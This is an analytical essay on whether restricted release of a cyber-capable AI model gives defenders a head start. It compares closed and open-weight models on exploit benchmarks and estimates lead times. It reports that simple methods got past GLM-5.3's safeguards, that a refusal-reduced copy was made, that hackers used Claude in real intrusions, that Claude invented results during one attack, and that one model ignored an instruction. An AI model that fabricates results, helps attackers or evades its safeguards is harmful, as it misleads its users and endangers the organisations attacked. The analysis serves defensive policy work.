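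The first premise is that the model gives attackers uplift, meaning they can achieve more with it than with what was already available. A high score on a hacking test doesn't establish this if an older public model would have been good enough for the attack. Anthropic claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If attackers could already find plenty of flaws with public models, only the leap in exploiting them would be a reason for restriction.

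How long restriction works depends on the lead time, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. Even supporters of restriction give different figures for how far other models trail. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, while Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates of three to seven months for Chinese models behind American ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also note that OpenAI released a model with scores close to those of Mythos Preview within weeks. The lead time lasts until attackers can use a comparable model for an attack, and OpenAI's release didn't necessarily end it because the public version had restrictions of its own.

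Whether defenders close flaws in time depends partly on what counts as closing them. Anthropic said in June that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but finding a flaw does not fix it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a November paper from Queen Mary University of London, offers better evidence. It compares large American firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not join. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, so the result covers only part of what it takes to close a flaw.

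The fourth premise is easy to overlook because every repair looks like progress. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the participating firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. That may be right, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. If a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the exploited share falls by 60%, but the extra repairs may not have stopped any attacks. They did stop some if attackers would otherwise have exploited more than 14, but that is hard to establish from the disclosures alone.

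Restricting access has costs beyond lost sales and inconvenience. Ee and Kraprayoon mention delays to useful innovations, a divide between those with access and those without, and the difficulty of checking a developer's claims about a model that outsiders can't use. Mosk adds that restricted release makes software security unequal between countries. A flaw in a Chinese firm's product is just as dangerous to its users even though the firm couldn't join Glasswing.

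### How much time restriction has to buy

A simple model illustrates how lead time and repair speed interact. Both the model and its numbers are invented for this discussion.

To close a flaw on one machine, defenders must write a fix and install it. This takes c months after a restricted release and c′ months after an open one. Restriction may well make c larger than c′, because fewer people can use the model to look for the flaw. Attackers get a comparable model T months after a restricted release, so T is the lead time. After an open release, they have the model from the first day.

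Exposure is the number of months in which attackers have the model and the flaw is still open. Under open release, attackers have the model from the start, so exposure is c′, the number of months defenders take to fix the flaw. Under restriction, defenders take c months and attackers catch up after T months, so exposure is max(0, c − T), which is zero if defenders finish first. Restriction helps when max(0, c − T) is less than c′.

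| | Restriction slows repair a little | Restriction slows repair a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Months to close after restricted release (c) | 8 | 12 |
| Months to close after open release (c′) | 6 | 6 |
| Lead time in months (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Exposure under restriction | 3 | 7 |
| Exposure under open release | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of restriction | 3 months less | 1 month more |

Attackers lose five months in both cases, but defenders lose two months in one and six in the other. The condition therefore simplifies to c − c′ < T, which means restriction helps if it delays defenders by less than it delays attackers.

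This also means that a restriction can't reduce exposure by more than T unless it makes repair faster. Z.ai's two-week delay could therefore have saved at most about two weeks for any one flaw. Once T is longer than c for a given flaw, keeping attackers out for another month doesn't reduce exposure to that flaw any further.

In the model, a maintainer who doesn't get access is no better or worse off under restriction than under open release. Suppose the maintainer can do nothing until month 5, when attackers and everyone else can download a comparable AI model. The maintainer then needs the usual six months to close the flaw, which takes until month 11. Attackers therefore have six months to use it, the same as under open release.

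Restriction makes things worse, as in the case where c is 12, only if the maintainer starts later than the attackers. That could happen if attackers stole the restricted model while the maintainer was still waiting for approval, or if the maintainer didn't hear about the new open-weight model for a while. It could also happen if attackers could exploit the flaw with weaker models all along, in which case the lead time for that flaw was zero.

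Many flaws never get closed, so the share that defenders close matters as well as the time they take. Suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws in some body of software during the lead time, maintainers fix 50% of those, and owners install 70% of the fixes. Then only 21% of the flaws (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7) are closed, and the other 79% are still open when attackers catch up.

If a better model raises the share of flaws found from 60% to 80%, the share closed rises to 28%. If the developer instead pays for more maintainers, and they fix 90% of what the original model finds, the share closed rises to about 38%. Even a model that found every flaw would raise the share closed to only 35% if maintainers still fixed half of them. With these numbers, a developer that wants a head start to work should spend its next dollar on fixing flaws rather than finding them, unless fixing is much more expensive to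 improve.

### A fuller model, and what both leave out

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by deciding when each side gets the new model. The defender then races to fix a set of flaws before the attacker can exploit them. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users install it gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the patch once it is out.

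In each round a player attempts one step, and the quality of their AI model determines the chance of success. An exploit does damage d × (1 − coverage), where d is the full damage and coverage is the share of machines with the patch. If 10% of machines install the patch each round, an attack three rounds after the patch is released does 70% of the full damage. The calculation works backwards from the last round to find the best strategy for each side.

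The defender gains when it has a better model while the attacker still has the previous one. Giving both sides the better model doesn't remove the attacker's advantage, and can make the defender worse off, because the defender has more steps to complete. Keeping the model from both doesn't help either. Landolt and colleagues find that releasing the model to defenders first remains the developer's best choice across the range of capability estimates they tried, even after subtracting what the developer loses by delaying the public launch.

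The result supports a head start, but the game leaves out two of its main difficulties. The game has only one developer, so no rival can end the lead time early. It also has only one defender, who always gets the new model first, so restriction never slows anyone's repairs. In the simpler model above, this means c equals c′, and restriction helps whenever T is greater than zero. The estimates of how good each AI model is at each step came from a panel of language models, not from measurements. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as a defender who can see everything the attacker is doing, which they say overstates the defender's strength.

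The model of exposure in months is much cruder. It counts a month of exposure on a power grid the same as a month on somebody's video player. It also assumes attackers use every opening they have, although each attack takes effort and they may prefer an easier target. Closing 21% of flaws need not prevent 21% of attacks, because an attacker who wants to break into a particular organisation may need only one of the remaining 79%. The model also treats the patch gap like any other period of exposure, although attackers can learn about a flaw from its public fix.

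T also differs between attackers. An intelligence agency might catch up in one month and a criminal gang in ten. With c = 8 and c′ = 6, restriction would then add a month of exposure to the agency but remove all exposure to the gang. Whether that leaves the machine's owner better off depends on which attacker the owner has more reason to fear.

Both models also cover only one generation of AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview, and had released Mythos 5.2 by November. Each new release could give its first users another lead over attackers, as Pilz and colleagues would predict. But it may also find flaws that the previous one missed, and maintainers may receive reports of those flaws while they are still working through the last batch.

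## How soon others catch up

In the simple model of exposure, restriction can save defenders at most the lead time, T, unless it also speeds up repair. Nobody can observe T directly, because criminals and intelligence agencies don't announce the day they get a good enough model. Researchers instead measure the lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones on tests.

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an evaluator gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds the closed model that scored about the same, and calculates the time between their release dates. If an open model released in June does as well as a closed one released that February, the lag is four months.

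Most of the closed models in these comparisons were on public sale, so attackers could try to misuse them from the first day and defenders had no head start. The lag is therefore more useful as a forecast than as a measure of lead time. If open-weight developers needed four months to match a public model from February, they might need about as long to match a restricted one.

### Four to seven months

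The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. The estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests mainly on 70 short tasks. They range from tasks that need a technical background but little knowledge of security to tasks that usually need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

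GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months when it tested open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities built in. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step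 or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The low end of "four to seven months" comes from short tasks, and the high end comes from a whole attack. AISI gives the seven-month figure less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skill as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. The rating combines results from several tests and adjusts statistically for the difficulty of each task. An early Axios report, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost, but CAISI measured it below both on its cyber tests.

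Mythos Preview was much further ahead, scoring 57% to GLM-5.2's 21% when CAISI ran ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains AISI had ever observed.

The next open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not repeat that result. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the institutes' joint testing, Kimi K3 failed to build a full exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models managed 20 on average.

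It did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. So an open-weight model could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network before any open-weight model had shown that it could build a full exploit for a browser engine. The range has no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results are only weak evidence of how the model would do against well-defended companies.

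### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August after a two-week delay it had announced on the 14th, which puts the release on or very near 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released them under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter the model with few restrictions.

The first fifty or so organisations to get Mythos Preview had a lead of 143 days, or about 4.7 months, from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Glasswing, to 28 August. This assumes that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview and that attackers had nothing comparable earlier.

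The best evidence that it is comparable comes from ExploitBench. The test, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, and gets all 16 if it makes V8 run arbitrary code.

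Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, ten per flaw. Mythos Preview built 56 full exploits and GLM-5.3 built 50, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in only 4 of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all those tasks.

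Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, but in its first run the model averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. It then changed three settings in the harness, the software around the model. Two controlled whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and passed it back to the model, and the third explicitly requested its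 reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top level of exploit on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported that open-weight models were falling further behind. Attackers who have the weights can change such settings as often as they like, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

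GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April model, but Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5, in June. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 at everything except finding flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits in 410 attempts (Kumari, from Anthropic) | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
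| ExploitBench points, one attempt per flaw (日本時事新聞, from Japan's institute) | 8.34 of 16 | Opus 4.8: 5.22 of 16 |
| ExploitBench score (CNA, from Z.ai) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws (CNA, from Z.ai) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours (CNA, from Z.ai) | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours (CNA, from Z.ai) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

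GLM-5.3 also trails at carrying out whole attacks. The AI security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of the attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

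A lead time of 4.7 months is a fair estimate for exploit-building. The lead may have been longer for whole attacks, since nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at those.

The 150 or so organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less time than earlier partners, with at most 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. Even if one of them had started on 2 June and reported a flaw that day, the standard 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen after the release.

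### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, while Epoch AI's cyber index puts it six to seven months behind. Counting back from late August, CAISI's estimate leads to late April, just after Mythos Preview appeared, so GLM-5.3 would have roughly caught up with that model. It would still have been behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's estimate, which leads to late January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6.

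Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws within about three months of Mythos 5's release, but was still well behind at exploiting them. An index that gives more weight to finding flaws will therefore show a shorter lag than one that gives more weight to exploiting them, even if both are done correctly. Epoch AI's index measures general ability rather than hacking specifically, and on it the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

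The measured gap between models also depends on how much time or how many tokens a test allows. In Z.ai's timed test, raising the limit from two hours to six let GLM-5.3 finish 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 finish 66 more, so a short test would have made the two models look closer than a long one. AISI checked for this effect on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and adding harder tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed model as before.

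The same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others, however. AISI estimates that a full run on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did on the range, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

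Release dates are convenient for dating a capability, but they leave out the time a developer spends using a model before announcing it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before 7 April and could already use it to find flaws. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before the public did, and its security partners were using it during the two-week delay. The date the weights were released is the right one when the concern is criminals who download models. For a government that might get early access from a developer, the relevant date is earlier, and outsiders may never learn it.

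The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows as closed models improve. On 27 August, the day before GLM-5.3 was probably released, anyone relying on downloaded models was still using something like Kimi K3, which had built no full exploits in the institutes' test.

ExploitBench scores may partly reflect memory, because the benchmark uses published flaws and a model may have seen the fix, an analysis or even a working exploit during training. GLM-5.3 is the later model and has had more opportunity to see these, so a comparison with Mythos Preview could overstate its relative ability. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training, and memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. When Irregular explicitly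 told it not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway and still gave the right answers.

Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so correcting for memory would lower both sides' scores and might not change the lag much. A model that remembers the code of a popular open-source program can still help an attacker find a flaw in it. But memorisation weakens any claim about how well the model would do on private software that wasn't in its training data.

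CAISI found a similar problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed that model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

All the evaluators have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells closed models and had defended Glasswing as a head start, so it gains if people believe that the danger has arrived and that open weights are to blame. But it also had to admit that a cheaper rival can now do what its best model did in April. Z.ai wanted to look like a challenger to Mythos, yet it published tests that it lost badly. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

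These interests don't seem to have changed the scores much, at least on ExploitBench. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 works out at 8.7 out of 16 points, the Japanese institute measured 8.34, and CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each flaw. There is no similar agreement for whole attacks, where each tester uses different simulations.

### Other ways a lead can end

Attackers can get a comparable closed model from a rival developer before anyone publishes the weights of one. OpenAI was selling such a model within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 performed comparably to Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step range. CAISI's results were mixed. GPT-5.5 scored 41% to Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench, but 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI improved its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber enough to beat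 even Mythos 5 on key tests.

CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores overstate what a customer could do with the public GPT-5.5. Defenders may therefore have kept their lead over most attackers, but that lead now depended on two companies' safeguards and security, and Anthropic controlled only its own.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that such copies look good on selected tests but don't perform as well as the original overall. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1,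 an earlier Z.ai model.

Restricting a model should make distillation harder, because it limits rivals' access to the answers they would train on. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, so a rival might gain some of that skill by distilling ordinary programming work from a public model.

Z.ai said it made GLM-5.3 by training the base model of GLM-5.2 further on longer and more varied tasks, and didn't mention distillation. Axios reported that the training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for attack. If both accounts are right, Z.ai caught up partly by directly training a skill that Anthropic's model had gained without specific training. Followers who do this can close the gap in hacking faster than the gap in general ability, and without paying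 for a new base model. Pilz and colleagues based their argument on the falling cost of training from scratch, which would then be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts.

Theft would leave defenders almost no lead over the thief. Someone who copied the weights of Mythos Preview in May could have used them from then on without monitoring or charges. A stolen login at a partner organisation would be less serious, because Anthropic could close the account once it noticed. Expanding Glasswing from fifty organisations to two hundred mostly increased this second risk. A competent thief would keep either theft quiet, so the 4.7 months is an upper limit on the lead in exploit-building, and the best-equipped attackers may have waited less.

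The last route is to misuse the public version of a restricted model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded 64% to 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product and used only simple methods, so the result doesn't rule out that a patient expert could succeed. But it suggests an ordinary criminal would have had far less trouble misusing GLM-5.3 in September than Fable. Kumari adds that Anthropic produced an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks.

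### What people expected in the spring

In spring 2026, the American security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that defenders had three to five months. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that time would run out between 7 July and 7 September, and GLM-5.3 arrived near the end of that range. AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from the same date, gives August to November. The three to seven months that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cited for Chinese models also fits GLM-5.3's arrival, but Ee and Kraprayoon's figure of eight months was too long.

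Anthropic's forecast is harder to score. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, meaning December 2026 at the earliest. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months after that forecast. One or two companies are not many, so the forecast may still come true as worded. But attackers need only one model they can download, so partners planning their repairs needed a forecast of when the first one would appear. Anyone who took Anthropic's forecast to mean they had six more months would have planned for about twice the time they got.

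To end the head start that began in April, Z.ai only had to match a model that was almost five months old when GLM-5.3 came out. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. He may be right about the frontier, since GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits when it was released.

The lead from Mythos 5 had not ended at that point. It is hard to predict from the trend how long it will last, because open-weight models have advanced in jumps. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days later. In that time, its models went from producing top-level exploits for none of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test to producing them for eight.

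## What attackers can already do with weaker models

GLM-5.3 arrived 4.7 months after Mythos Preview, but those months helped defenders only if Mythos Preview offered attackers something that older models didn't. Several security researchers doubted this within days of Anthropic's announcement. They ran cheaper models in their own harness and reported finding many of the same flaws. If they were right, attackers could have done the same, and Anthropic kept very little from them by restricting its model.

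Most of the researchers who made this argument work for companies that sell security tools built on other companies' models, so they gain if customers believe that the harness matters more than the model. Anthropic gains if customers believe the opposite.

### Eight cheap models and a famous flaw

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Its founder, Fort, tested eight cheap models on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April, and described the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did, and asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

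The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole flaw in one response and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, wrongly called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning that a model's size or price poorly predicts how well it will do on the next task.

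A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in the original code in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that reports a flaw in any code it is given will also report the real ones, so the first result is much less impressive than it looked.

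False alarms matter more in a large program. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flagged every flawed function and two thirds of the others would produce 6,660 false alarms. Repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, so the rate on ordinary functions is probably much lower, but even a 5% rate would mean about 500 false alarms. Maintainers would have to read them all. An attacker who can easily test each flagged function on a private copy of the program may not mind, since one real flaw can be enough.

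Fort had also told the models where to look. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that they received detailed context and hints, and commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to looking for a needle next to a single straw. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, searched OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

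Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what these models would do alone. He argues that a good harness narrows the search before the model judges anything, so a small model in a real system would also see short, promising pieces of code. That may be true, but his test skipped the narrowing step. In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he asked critics to look instead at the previously unknown flaws AISLE had found in real software.

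### Searching a whole program

AISLE's results are better evidence. The company has run its system since mid-2025 on models from several companies, and it reports more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. By its own count of the public record, AISLE and Anthropic each had three catalogued vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD release cycle. That is a small sample, and either company may have found others that it hadn't yet published.

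Niels Provos, a security engineer formerly at Google, had a personal reason to test Anthropic's claim, because he had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes IronCurtain, his free, open-source harness. One AI agent directs the investigation and sends specialised agents to read code or test ideas. All the agents share a written journal, so none has to hold the whole search in memory.

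The harness, using the public model Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the old OpenBSD flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. Provos then reproduced the crash with Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. This was a weak test because he already knew which code to search. He then improved the harness and ran it on current software, where it found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects.

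Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 found, without help, a flaw that had been in a common library for 18 years. One investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM-5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens as either, but its tokens were so cheap that the total was close to Sonnet's.

Provos is withholding the projects' names while their maintainers prepare fixes, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the flaws were to find. A smaller model that he hoped to run on an ordinary workstation couldn't operate the harness at all. GLM-5.1 found the library flaw, but Provos needed a stronger model, Opus 4.7, and his own expertise to work out how much damage the flaw could do.

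Other searches had similar results. SANS, which sells security training, cites an April 2026 paper in which researchers found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome with a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built harness. Chrome is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, so neglected code is unlikely to explain the result. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could do much of the work on flaws that Anthropic had publicised, though Vidoc found it difficult to make the process reliable.

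Together, these results make it very likely that a competent attacker could find serious unknown flaws without Mythos Preview, but they don't show that the attacker would find as many. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The timing of the increase suggests that public models weren't as good at finding flaws. However, some of the increase may be due to extra effort, since the Mythos announcement made many companies look harder, and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same period.

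### How much is the model and how much the harness

Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, compared how well models find one type of access-control flaw, in which an application returns another user's data without checking whether the requester is allowed to see it. It scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports). F1 is low if either is low, so a model can't score well by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of, or by reporting everything.

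In June, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a test of finding flaws in applications, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). It had little more than a prompt and cost about $0.17 per real flaw found. The best Claude model scored 37%, but Semgrep ran the test once, on one set of applications, so a two-point difference means very little. Semgrep's own harness made a far bigger difference, raising GPT-5.5's score from 20% to 61%. The harness is software that first lists the places worth checking and then directs the model to them.

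Two months later Semgrep was able to run Mythos itself, because Anthropic had made it available in its Claude Security product. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of the 144 real flaws in the test set, ranking 15th of 17 configurations for recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% | not known |
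| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Mythos's low score doesn't show that it is bad at finding flaws. It was tested through Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models were instructions-led to look for the kind being tested. Semgrep also scored Mythos's answers with a different method. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 6.5 times as high in one harness as in another, so Mythos's low score may be mostly due to Claude Security. GLM-5.2's F1 score also changed between tests, falling from 39% in June to 27% in August.

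GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2 on Semgrep's test, although it was far better at building exploits when Japan's AI Safety Institute compared them. Semgrep's results are therefore little guide to how well a model builds exploits. But they show that for a common and damaging kind of flaw, a restricted model may add nothing to what an attacker can already buy or download.

*Baselines Before Architecture* also warns against giving harnesses too much credit. It argues that researchers can't tell whether a specialised harness contributed anything unless they also run the same model in an ordinary coding tool. Provos reports no such baseline, so his harness may have mattered less than he thinks. This makes no practical difference to an attacker, since both Provos's harness and GLM-5.1 are available to anyone.

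In *Open weight models vs frontier models*, the security firm Hacktron tested eight models on the same application with the same harness. The open-weight models found fewer flaws than the best closed ones, but Hacktron called the gap narrow. The models can't simply have remembered the fixes, because those came out after the models' training data ended.

### Why finding a flaw is not enough

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, was one of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and it tested other frontier models alongside it. Cloudflare reports that the other models found a fair number of the same bugs and sometimes explained thoughtfully why they mattered, but stopped without establishing whether the bugs were exploitable. Mythos Preview went on to combine minor bugs, which would normally have sat in a backlog, into a single serious exploit. All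 the models ran in the same harness, so the harness can't explain this difference.

The result fits Anthropic's Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 hardly ever produced a working exploit and Mythos Preview often did. It also fits Fort's own findings. When he asked his models how to get past the main obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none gave the method that Mythos Preview had used. Several gave other methods that he thought plausible but didn't test.

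Fort accepts that exploit-building may depend more on frontier models, but he considers it less relevant to Glasswing because defenders mostly need to find, sort and fix flaws. That is a good argument for giving cheap models to defenders who can't get Mythos Preview. It doesn't support giving Mythos Preview to everyone, because that would provide attackers with the exploit-building ability they lack and defenders need least.

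Attackers need that part more for some targets than for others. Breaking into an up-to-date browser takes a sophisticated exploit, but many websites and company servers have weak passwords or will give data to anyone who requests it. The attacks that became public in 2025 and 2026 were mostly on targets like these.

### Attacks with models that were not restricted

In November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic reported that hackers probably sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. Blaze Media's *Unprecedented* quotes Anthropic's findings that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work but also invented results,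 so the hackers had to check every success it reported.

That percentage measures how the hackers divided the work, not uplift. A state-sponsored group can hire skilled people, and might have got into the same organisations without Claude, but more slowly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the report because it lacked the technical details that would let others recognise the attack.

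Check Point Research considers a later case better documented. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used a similar system to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and investigators recovered a record of how it happened. This is stronger evidence of uplift, because nine agencies in about seven weeks is a lot for someone working alone. The break-ins happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

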